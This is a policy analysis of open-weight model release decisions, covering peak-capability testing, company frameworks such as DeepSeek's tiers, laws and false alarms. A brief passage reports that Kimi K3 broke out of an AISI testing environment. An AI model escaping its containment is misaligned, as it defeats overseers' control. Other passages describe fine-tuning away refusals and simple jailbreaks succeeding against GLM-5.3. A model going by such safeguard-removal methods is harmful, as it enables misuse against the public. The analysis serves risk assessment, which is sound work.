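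The boundary between green and yellow is the relevant one for a developer deciding whether to publish weights at once and without restrictions. The green zone is close to the peak-capability rule because it takes account of the most harmful modified versions, but resilience can move its threshold. For example, a country that introduces DNA screening could tolerate a more capable model than before.

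Resilience is sensible to consider but difficult to use in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little concrete evidence about how well resilience measures against AI risks work. Published weights also reach every country, and a pandemic that starts in a poorly prepared one can spread to the rest. A developer should therefore be slow to raise its threshold just because its home market is well defended. Raman and colleagues make more modest use of differences in resilience, concluding that developers might set a firm limit earlier for biological and similar weapons than for cyberattacks, because repairing software is usually faster and cheaper than building physical defences.

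### Counting the same danger twice

Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open-weight model by the highest capability that others could get out of it. They also say that the capability threshold should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones. A developer that does both may count the same danger twice.

In the invented example from earlier, a model scored 38 once its refusals were gone and 47 after further training with a web browser, against a threshold of 45. The developer could account for those 9 points by comparing 47 with 45, or it could skip the extra training and compare 38 with a threshold lowered by 9 points, to 36. Either way, it keeps the weights private. But if it compares the peak score with the lowered threshold, it counts the possibility of further training twice and will also reject a model whose peak is only 40.

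Tse and colleagues partly avoid the problem because they apply the lower threshold to the model's capability "as released", so the lower threshold could substitute for a test of peak capability. But they also give reasons other than fine-tuning for lowering it, including the wider range of people who would have the model and the lack of oversight. Those reasons can justify a lower threshold even for a peak score.

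Suppose ten people try to use a model for an attack. The company's monitoring stops eight of them if it hosts the model, and none if the weights are public. If the model's score and the chance of success for each person who isn't stopped are the same in both cases, publishing the weights leads to five times as many successful attacks on average. To keep the risk equal, the developer would have to set a lower threshold for open-weight models, accepting only those that give each attacker a fifth of that chance.

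Whether the developer should lower *T* depends on how it chose *T*. If it chose a level that is acceptable for a monitored service, it should use a lower one for public weights. But OpenAI requires special safeguards only for models that reach its High threshold, which implies that it considers anything below that level tolerable without them. The loss of monitoring is therefore a poor reason to lower that threshold.

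The margin can overlap with peak testing in the same way. Raman and colleagues justify theirs partly by the unreliability of safeguards, which a peak score already accounts for. They also cite the falling cost of computing and how hard it is to draw out a model's full ability, neither of which a peak score fully covers. A developer can avoid double counting by recording the reason for each reduction in the threshold and checking whether that reason has already raised the score.

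### The value of waiting

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still release them later, but it cannot undo a release. Kapoor and colleagues note that even if websites stop offering the file, people who already have it can pass it on directly. Waiting therefore has a value of its own when the developer expects to learn something in the meantime.

Suppose that publishing a model would bring the public a benefit of 4 in each of the next two half-years. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it causes a loss of *L*, and half a year of further work would reveal whether it is. If the developer waits, it loses the first half-year's benefit and then publishes only if the model proves safe:

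Release now: 4 + 4 − 0.1*L* = 8 − 0.1*L*

Wait: 0.9 × 4 = 3.6

Waiting is better when *L* is greater than 44, but releasing now still has a positive expected value until *L* reaches 80. A developer that weighs only expected benefits against expected harms is comparing releasing now with never releasing, so it would wrongly release now when *L* is between 44 and 80.

With a benefit of *b* per half-year and a probability of danger *p*, waiting wins when:

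*L* > *b*(1 + *p*)/*p*

If the chance of danger is 1% instead of 10%, the loss has to be greater than 404, which is 101 times the benefit of 4. A pandemic could be far more than 101 times as bad as losing half a year's use of one model.

Hosting the model is a better option if the harm would come only in the second half-year, because the developer can offer the model immediately, study it, and withdraw it before the loss occurs if it proves dangerous. This is worth 4 + 3.6 = 7.6, assuming that hosting brings the same benefits as releasing the weights. If the weights were already public, the developer would discover the danger too late to prevent the loss.

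The calculation depends heavily on what the developer learns by waiting. If half a year's work would identify a dangerous model only half the time, waiting is worth 3.8 − 0.05*L* and is never the best choice. Publishing at once is better if the loss *L* is below 80, and not publishing at all is better if it is above 80. A developer that delays a release should therefore know which tests it will run in the meantime. It can also watch how people use closed models of similar ability, which, on AISI's estimate, will have been available for several months. It loses less by waiting if a staged release provides some of the benefits early.

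A rival can remove the advantage of waiting. Suppose another company is certain to publish an equal model at the end of the half-year, without checking whether it is dangerous. If the first developer waits, the public loses the early benefit of 4 and still faces the 10% chance of *L*. Waiting is worth 4 − 0.1*L*, which is 4 less than releasing now, whatever the size of *L*. If the rival instead publishes on the first day, the public gets the same benefits and faces the same risk whether or not the developer waits.

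More often, the developer will be unsure what its rival will do. If there is a 50% chance that the rival publishes at the end of the half-year, waiting is better only when *L* is greater than 84. If the chance is 90%, *L* must be greater than 404. These estimates can be self-fulfilling. If two developers each think the other is 90% likely to publish, both will publish a model with a possible loss of 300, though either would have waited without a rival.

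For that reason, a developer should give much more weight to a model that is already public than to one it expects to be released. It should also check that the public model is equivalent to its own. A rival's hosted model is not equivalent to an open-weight one, because the rival can still restrict or withdraw it.

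## Which developers and laws apply the rule

No major developer or law applies the peak-capability rule in full. Among developers, OpenAI came closest when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful tasks before releasing it. California's legislature passed the bill that came closest to the rule, but the governor vetoed it. In December 2026, DeepSeek adopted a policy that can prevent public download of its most capable models, but the policy's test is weaker than the rule requires.

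The table compares the main policies and laws. The entries for Meta, Google and Mistral describe their positions in 2025.

| Developer or law | Version tested | Credit for safeguards | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For gpt-oss, versions fine-tuned for harm | Yes | No release unless the safeguards are sufficient |
| Meta | The model with tools an attacker might add | Yes | No release at "high"; development stops at "critical" |
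| Google | The model, tested for "critical capability levels" | Yes | No general release without an approved safety case |
| Mistral | No published tests for dangerous capabilities | An input filter | No published threshold |
| DeepSeek | The weights without its online filters | Yes, preferably for lasting safeguards | At the top tier, no public weights without a documented margin |
| Z.AI, for GLM-5.3 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
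| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | The model and modified copies | Only if they reduce the risk from modified copies too | Ban on release |
| EU Code of Practice | The model, with elicitation as good as a likely attacker's | Yes, if they withstand attack | No release until the risk is acceptable |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The company decides | The company decides | The company must follow its own published policy |

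### OpenAI, Meta, Google and Mistral

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows credit for safeguards even when the weights will be public. If fine-tuned gpt-oss had reached the High threshold, OpenAI could in principle have published it with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, though it is hard to see which safeguards would have done so. Under a strict reading, OpenAI would therefore have had to keep the weights private, but the framework leaves that judgement to the company. It did not have to decide because gpt-oss scored below High.

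In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the release of gpt-oss to allow more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and pointed out that OpenAI could not take the weights back after publishing them. The company published them less than four weeks later.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, is more explicit about the consequences of a high rating. The framework describes catastrophic scenarios and rates a model by how much the model would help someone carry one out. If a model would "uniquely enable" such a scenario, Meta rates it critical and stops development. If the model would help significantly but not be enough by itself, Meta rates it high and restricts it to a small group of researchers. Meta can release only models rated moderate or lower.

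Testers at Meta are supposed to account for the tools and scaffolding that an attacker could add. But Meta can also use mitigations to lower a high rating to moderate, so the outcome for open weights depends on which mitigations it counts. Refusal training should not count. Because Meta uses the word "uniquely", the baseline can also change as other models are released. If another public model already makes a scenario possible, Meta can argue that its own model does not uniquely enable it.

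Outsiders have had little chance to see how Meta resolves these questions. According to *Beyond the Binary*, Meta released its most advanced open-weight series in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its framework, which does not commit Meta to doing so. The models may have been well below the limit, or Meta may have relied on safeguards that did not last.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Under the 2025 version, a model that reaches a misuse level needs a safety case before general release, and the safety case can rely on mitigations. Google also publishes the weights of its Gemma models. When it released Gemma 3 in March 2025, it said it had tested whether the model could help people make harmful substances, because of the model's stronger scientific skills,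 and that the results indicated a low risk. The short statement did not describe any version fine-tuned for harm.

Mistral, the leading French developer of open-weight models, had published much less. *Beyond the Binary* found in July 2025 that Mistral's safety framework covered only input moderation, with no further capability testing. Mistral has since made more demanding commitments by signing the EU's Code of Practice.

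### DeepSeek's three tiers

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, which it divides into cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, gives a detailed account of it for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi. DeepSeek assesses the release of weights separately from its website and API. In each risk area, it places a model in one of three tiers by comparing it with other companies' models:

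| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model in a reference set | The model passes the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above that model, but below the frontier reference set | Analysis against a "red line", strict mitigations, a test without guardrails, and approval by an ethics committee; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
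| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier reference level | The red-line analysis must show a documented margin of safety |

The tiers apply to each area separately, so a model with modest general ability can still reach L3 in cybersecurity. If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it may pause the release, release a different version instead or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

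The test without guardrails is the part that most resembles the peak-capability rule. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that the test is there because the guardrails on DeepSeek's servers do not come with the weights. 刘 reports that every model intended for download must undergo this test in all four areas, whereas 程 lists it as a condition for L2.

A commentary by 数码风物志 (2026), *DeepSeek首次划定AI安全红线，以后顶尖模型都不能随便开源了吗？*, says the test switches off the server's filters and detection systems to imitate someone who downloads the weights and runs them directly. That would test the model as released, with its refusals intact, so in the invented example from earlier it would produce the score of 5, not the peak of 47.

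DeepSeek may get a higher figure than that if its questions are mild enough for the model to answer, but the test would still miss any capability that extra training on biology or hacking could add. None of the three accounts mentions fine-tuning the model for harm, or even training out its refusals. DeepSeek's test improves on testing a hosted service with all its filters running, but it does not measure peak capability.

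DeepSeek's policy allows credit for safeguards. The company assesses a model's capabilities, then whether the model tends to use them, and finally whether the mitigations available for that form of release can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. For L2 models, it prefers mitigations that remain effective after release. That preference is sound. It would favour filtering the training data over running a filter on the server and, if applied strictly, would rule out most credit for refusal training. But DeepSeek's measures for open-weight releases also include licence terms and a model card, neither of which prevents an adversary from changing the weights.

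DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to. This distinction matters for loss of control, where the worry is what a model might do without being asked, but much less for misuse, because a person with the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

### What the tiers leave out

DeepSeek's red line is meant to be an absolute limit, but the company has to do the red-line analysis only at tier L2 and above, and the threshold for L2 rises whenever somebody publishes a stronger open-weight model.

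Suppose the dangerous level is 45 and another company has already published a model that scores 50. A new DeepSeek model that scores 47 would count as L1. It would still need to pass the ordinary safety assessment, but DeepSeek would not have to compare it with the red line. It would fail the peak-capability rule. DeepSeek could reply that the model adds little to what attackers already have, which is the usual argument for judging models by marginal risk.

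The policy partly addresses how small increases add up. When DeepSeek estimates a risk, it records how severe and how likely the harm is, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and the marginal and cumulative contribution of the release. The cumulative figure could reveal a series of small steps that each looked harmless. DeepSeek would then have to act on that figure even when the marginal one was close to zero.

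The strictest tier, L3, may rarely apply, because a model has to match the frontier in a risk area to reach it, and 刘 describes that frontier in terms of models available only through controlled channels. If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones in cybersecurity, as AISI found in July 2026, most of DeepSeek's models will fall into L1 or L2 in that area, even as they become more dangerous in absolute terms. The requirement for a documented margin would apply only once DeepSeek caught up.

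DeepSeek decides all of this internally. Its ethics committee has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts when necessary. Some of those teams have an interest in releasing the model. The company also documents the margin internally, so outsiders may never learn how large it was. 程 lists measuring that margin among the problems the industry still has to solve.

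In the policy, DeepSeek promises to disclose more than before. Each model card is to confirm that the company assessed the model under the policy, name the risk areas, and summarise the results, including any from outside evaluators, and the reasons for the release decision. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported that the company had tested its models for frontier risks internally, and that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, did not publish their findings.

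DeepSeek also commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate its model V4-Pro-0813, and Concordia AI published the results on November 25, 2026. If "0813" means the version dates from August 13, the report came out more than three months later. Outsiders could use it to judge the model, but it came too late for them to argue about the release.

### Z.AI, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot

Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, after the staged access described earlier, and used the time before publication for more than testing. It also carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

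Those warnings could reduce the harm from the release even if they did not lower the model's peak capability. An organisation that repairs a flaw in July is safer when an attacker starts using the same model in August. But Z.AI could warn only the organisations whose flaws it knew about, and the weights will remain available when other flaws appear in later software.

Z.AI has not disclosed whether it tested a version of GLM-5.3 fine-tuned for harm, or what result would have stopped the release. Three months after the release, it published a framework with Concordia AI that calls for such tests, so the next large GLM release will be better evidence of whether Z.AI follows the framework.

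Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI have disclosed even less about how they decide whether to release weights. According to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*, Alibaba's published principles for its Qwen models are reliability, safety, privacy and human oversight, and Tencent's framework covers data, algorithms and operations. The article mentions no capability threshold for release at either company.

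The companies' recent releases are more informative than their principles. Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at an event that month that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do harm.

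The method determines how much Tencent's and Moonshot's changes would protect a downloaded model. Refusal training or unlearning would be fairly easy to reverse, while the effects of filtering the training data might last longer. A low score on the released version would not show which method a company had used, but fine-tuning the model on hacking tasks before release could.

Moonshot has particular reasons to examine its models more closely. According to Mint, Moonshot began a review after researchers got its Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons. Ding and Anderson also report that Kimi K3 broke out of a testing environment run by AISI. The peak-capability rule addresses only misuse, as in the first incident, and not problems of control, as in the second.

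### California's attempt to cover modified copies

*Beyond the Binary* observes that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. A law could prevent this by holding every developer to the same standard, and California came close to passing such a law in 2024.

The bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have barred developers from releasing such a model to the public if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage.

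Derivatives included unmodified copies, fine-tuned copies and copies combined with other software. These are nearly the same versions that the peak-capability formula covers. If a developer's own model refused to help with a pathogen but a cheaply altered copy did help, the developer would have had to consider the altered copy. Safeguards would have mattered only to the extent that they also reduced the risk from such copies.

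Under the bill, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model, with the duties that entailed. A model fine-tuned with less would generally have remained a derivative of the original. OpenAI later assumed a seven-figure computing budget for the adversary in its gpt-oss tests, so the bill would have made developers consider somewhat better-funded modifications than OpenAI did.

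SB 1047 differed from the rule in two ways. It relied on a legal standard of reasonableness, which a court might have had to interpret, rather than a maximum score. It also covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which would cost about $6 million at $3 an hour, so the bill would not have applied to it.

The bill's final text required developers to be able to shut down only the copies of a model that they controlled. This addressed an earlier worry that they would have to be able to shut down every copy, which is impossible with open weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous.

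### California and New York after the veto

California then passed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they identify catastrophic risks, set thresholds and decide whether their mitigations are adequate. The law defines deployment to include making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which fits a release of weights.

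SB 53 contains no separate standard for open-weight models. A developer may test only the released version, count refusal training as a safeguard and publish a model above its own threshold if its framework allows that. The law does require the developer to "comply with" its framework, so California could seek a fine if a company wrote the peak-capability rule into its policy and then ignored it.

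New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed on amendments that modelled the law on SB 53, which has no such prohibition. The amended law, due to take effect in January 2027, relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reporting.

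### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act treats open models more strictly as they become more capable. Providers of models under free and open-source licences are exempt from some of its documentation duties if they publish the weights and certain other information. This exception "shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model has such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in the Californian laws. Providers of these models must evaluate them, carry out adversarial testing and mitigate the risks.

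The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting those duties. Its safety and security chapter is closer to the peak-capability rule than any other current official guidance. Signatories agree to draw out a model's abilities with methods at least as good as those of the attackers they worry about. The chapter lists fine-tuning as one such method. Signatories also agree to set risk tiers in advance and include a safety margin.

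The chapter gives credit for safeguards, but signatories must check that their safeguards will withstand attacks, including fine-tuning, and must take account of how they will distribute the model. A company that publishes its weights would have trouble showing that refusal training meets those requirements. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the signatory must reduce it before going ahead, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For open weights, only the steps taken before release are much use.

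*Beyond the Binary* notes that the Code recognises that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and encourages their developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. Documentation helps a hospital or bank use the model safely, but it does not reduce what an adversary can do with the model.

The Code uses a moving baseline in its rules on theft. Signatories must protect their models' weights from being stolen, except when a model is less capable than one that anyone can already download. This exemption makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. The same reasoning would allow the series of small increases described earlier if it were applied to the release of weights.

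OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed the Code, while Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the Act but can choose another way to show that it does. The elicitation standard therefore binds some developers of open-weight models more clearly than others. Each signatory also decides for itself what level of risk it will accept under the Code.

### Guidance in the United States and China

US federal policy has never restricted the publication of weights on these grounds. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that the evidence was not strong enough either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks increased. The NTIA assessed open models by their marginal risk, so a dangerous peak score would not by itself have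 justified a restriction.

In the same month, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued draft guidance on managing misuse risk. It advises developers to consider how malicious actors could modify a model, and warns that developers will have few options once the weights are widely available. The guidance is voluntary and sets no score at which a developer should keep the weights private. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that led to this work and that had also established reporting requirements for advanced models.

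China's government has more power over what companies publish, but *Beyond the Binary* describes the country's 2023 measures on generative AI as dealing mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, for open and closed models alike. Tse and colleagues cite more specific advice from TC260, a national standards body, that developers and open-source communities strengthen their rules on disclosing risks and prohibited uses. Neither the measures nor the advice sets a capability threshold for open weights.

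Ding and Anderson report that in October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. Large language models that officials consider "world-leading" might also face limits on their use abroad. If the final rules treated a public download as an export, they could keep a capable model's weights private regardless of the developer's policy. But the rules would be meant to protect China's strategic interests, and their threshold might have little to do with how much a model helps a terrorist.

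The Chinese government has also encouraged open releases. *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* (Webster, 2026) quotes President Xi Jinping's July 2026 call to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Chinese companies had continued to publish weights, although observers had been predicting a turn towards closed models since early 2025.

### Promises and release decisions

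Companies have written these policies, but there is much less evidence that the policies have changed a decision. OpenAI's delay of gpt-oss is the clearest case, because the chief executive gave safety testing as the reason. OpenAI was willing to wait a few weeks for the results, but the model passed, so the company did not have to give up a finished product.

Alibaba may have had commercial reasons for keeping its flagship's weights private, although the decision looks more like the outcome the rule would require. A company that sells access to its best model has reason to prevent people from running it elsewhere, and Alibaba had already kept the weights of Qwen2.5-Max private in January 2025, long before the proposed export ban. To attribute the recent decision to safety, one would want to see a test result, a threshold set before the test and a statement connecting the two.

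The reductions in cyber ability at Tencent and Moonshot have a similar problem. Ding and Anderson place them after the government's proposal, so the companies may have been trying to stay within future export rules. That would still be a change in behaviour, and perhaps a useful one, but it would be evidence of the influence of law more than of the companies' own safety policies.

The incentives to act are growing. In October 2026, according to Ding and Anderson, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. DeepSeek published its policy about two months later, though the timing does not prove that the attacks led to the policy. DeepSeek has not yet shown what it would do with a model in the L3 tier.

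There seems to be no public case in which a developer fine-tuned a model to estimate its peak capability, found the result above a threshold it had already announced, and withheld the weights for that reason. This may be because few open-weight developers have run such tests. It may also be because a company that gets a worrying result can offer the model as a hosted service and never mention that it considered publishing the weights. A public record of planned releases, opened before testing begins, would make those decisions visible.

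## Objections from cost and false alarms

A false alarm occurs when a developer holds back a model whose release would have done little harm. The peak-capability rule makes false alarms more likely, because testers look for the highest score they can produce and ignore safeguards that would have stopped some people from misusing the model. False alarms are also hard to notice, because nobody finds out that a model kept private would have been safe to release, whereas the harm from releasing a dangerous model may eventually be discovered.

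A model can fail the test and still be harmless if its top score was partly luck, if nobody likely to misuse it could build the version that failed, or if the test measures something that wouldn't help a real attacker.

### Luck in the highest score

Suppose a developer builds ten versions of a model, all with a true score of 42, and the threshold is 45. Each test result has a random error of 3 points, meaning that about two thirds of results fall within 3 points of the true score. Some versions will get lucky, and the testers report the luckiest one. If the errors are independent and follow a normal curve, the average result is:

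expected top score = true score + *c* × error

The factor *c* grows with the number of versions:

| Versions tested | *c* | Average excess with an error of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 6.5 |

With ten versions, the top score will be about 4.6 points too high on average, so the developer will typically report 46 or 47 for a model whose true score is 42. Testing ten versions instead of one raises the chance of a false alarm from 16% to 82%.

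A standard error of 3 points is realistic. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions. If each answer is marked right or wrong and the questions are independent, a score of 36% has a standard error of nearly 4 points.

The testers can correct this by using the first set of tasks only to choose the winner, then testing the winner again on fresh tasks and reporting only the second score. Luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so the winner's expected score falls back to 42 and the chance of a false alarm falls back to 16%. Averaging the two scores would restore half of the excess.

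The correction requires writing fresh tasks. Splitting TroubleshootingBench in half would avoid this work, but would raise the error on each half to more than 5 points.

The figure of 4.6 is close to a worst case. If one version is much better than the others, it will usually score highest anyway, and luck will add little to the top score. The errors are also unlikely to be fully independent when every version answers the same questions. If those questions happen to suit the model, all ten scores rise together, which fresh tasks can also reveal.

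Testers can better account for elicitation methods they never tried by adding a separate margin than by leaving the luck in the top score. The amount of luck depends on the number of versions and the noise in the test, which have little to do with how much capability the testers missed.

### Versions few people could build

A developer may be able to make a more dangerous version of its model than any likely attacker could, because it has better tools and data. If only the developer's version crosses the threshold, withholding the weights may prevent very little harm.

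The usual reply is that one capable group can share its altered copy with everyone. People already share copies with the refusals removed, which are cheap to make. It is less clear that anyone would spend a million dollars improving a model's virology skills and then give it away, although a biology company might for honest reasons. The altered copies that attackers find online may therefore be closer in capability to the helpful-only version than to the peak. In the earlier invented example, they would score about 38 instead of 47.

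*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that automated tests, attacks by expert testers and trials with human participants each rest on different assumptions about the attacker. Two of these methods can therefore produce different results for the same model without either being wrong.

A developer can make this kind of false alarm easier to recognise by reporting the best score at several budgets. Suppose a model reaches 38 with $1,000 of further work, 40 with $50,000 and 47 with $2 million. If the threshold is 45, the decision depends only on whether somebody would spend $2 million, and people can argue about that openly. If the scores were 38, 46 and 47, almost any serious adversary could cross the threshold for $50,000. The biology results for gpt-oss were closer to the second pattern, because most of the improvement came from removing refusals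 and adding a browser.

### Test scores and laboratory work

An accurate test score can still exaggerate the danger if a model that does well on the test doesn't help people do laboratory work. The best evidence on this is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience.

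The participants, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Half could use the internet but no language models. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before the researchers assigned the groups.

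The researchers set five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They told participants what to achieve, but participants had to find a method, pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and work without human help. The judges did not know which group had produced each sample.

The main outcome was success in all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models made no detectable difference, but the estimate is very imprecise because so few people succeeded. The 95% interval runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times it.

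The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, and they finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance. The researchers also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people completed the step in the model group than in the group without models. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the estimated improvement on a typical task was 1.42 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

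In the chat records, the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often gave them the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, which may help explain why the help was limited. An expert might have noticed these errors, but a novice has little basis for doubting a confident answer or knowing what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

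The models available to participants included OpenAI's o3, which by then had beaten the expert scores on three of the four biology tests OpenAI was using. A developer that treated those results as proof of danger would have overestimated how much the model helped novices in this trial. Fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 on many of the same tests, so the trial also gives some indirect support to OpenAI's view that gpt-oss was below its High threshold.

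But the trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the tasks were much harder than they expected. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The choice of measure also matters. Raman and colleagues proposed a limit of 25 percentage points on the increase in an attacker's chance of success. A rough calculation from the trial's counts puts the upper end of the interval for the main outcome at about 7 points, well within that limit. Yet an increase from 6.6% to 13% would roughly double the number of novices who succeed, which could matter a great deal if thousands of people were trying. On cell culture alone, the average increase was 13.5 points and the upper end about 29, so a developer using the stricter check could not have ruled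 out a 25-point gain.

The trial cannot show how much later models help. Hong and colleagues observe that newer systems specialised in biology make fewer errors in sequence analysis, which was one of the main obstacles for their participants. People are also getting better at using these tools. The participants used general-purpose chat interfaces, so the trial did not test models fine-tuned for biology or connected to laboratory automation. For these reasons, the researchers warn against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk. The study also left out obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory, both of which would be problems for a real attacker.

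A trial using computer-based tasks found a much larger effect. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biosecurity problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert results, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

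These two trials are compatible. Language models already help novices a lot with planning an experiment and answering questions about it, which are real parts of the work. The laboratory trial suggests that other parts then become the obstacles. A high benchmark score is a reason to take a model seriously, but it doesn't measure how many of those obstacles remain.

OpenAI faced this uncertainty in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. It called this a precaution and said it did not have definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The rating may have been a false alarm. Hong and colleagues did not list ChatGPT Agent among the models in their trial, so their result doesn't show whether it was. A mistake would have caused relatively little loss, because OpenAI could add safeguards and still offer the product. The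 same rating for an open-weight model would have kept the weights private, so a mistake would have caused a larger loss.

### What the release of GLM-5.2 can show

Some capable open-weight models are already public, and a sceptic could ask whether the predicted harm has occurred. GLM-5.2 is a good test case because the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.AI released it in June 2026.

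GLM-5.2 also had few refusals to remove, so in cybersecurity and biology it was already close to a helpful-only version at release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found the model only a few months behind leading closed models in those areas. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

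These results describe the model's abilities and its willingness to help, but they don't show what anyone has done with a downloaded copy. The same is true of a later assessment of GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They conclude that its release significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though they acknowledge that defenders can benefit too. They work at Anthropic, which sells competing models. Their conclusion is plausible, but it is a prediction from tests.

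There is some evidence that other models have been misused. CrowdStrike reported that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, though it is hard to know how many of those attacks would have failed without it. Investigators who find malicious code may also be unable to tell whether a model wrote it, or which one.

Even if nobody ever connects GLM-5.2 to a catastrophe, that will be weak evidence that its release was safe. Suppose one person believes the release added a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, and another believes it added none. By the end of 2026, the weights had been public for about six and a half months. The first person would have put the chance of no catastrophe from the release in that time at 99.5%, and the second at 100%. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely to be right would, after seeing no catastrophe, lower the first person's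 chance of being right only from 50% to 49.9%. It would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to rule out a yearly risk of 1% with 95% confidence.

A few months without incident after a model's release are better evidence about common harms than about rare ones. If someone had predicted twenty extra ransomware attacks a month and investigators could identify them reliably, six months without any would be strong evidence against the prediction. Biological attacks are rare and take a long time to prepare, so the absence of one so soon after release is very weak evidence about the risk.

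### How many alarms are false

Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms if few models are dangerous. If developers wanted to publish 100 models and 5 were dangerous, a test that flagged 95% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones would flag about 24 models, 19 of them safe.

| | One test | Two independent tests, withholding only if both flag the model |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models flagged | 4.75 | 4.51 |
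| Safe models flagged | 19 | 3.8 |
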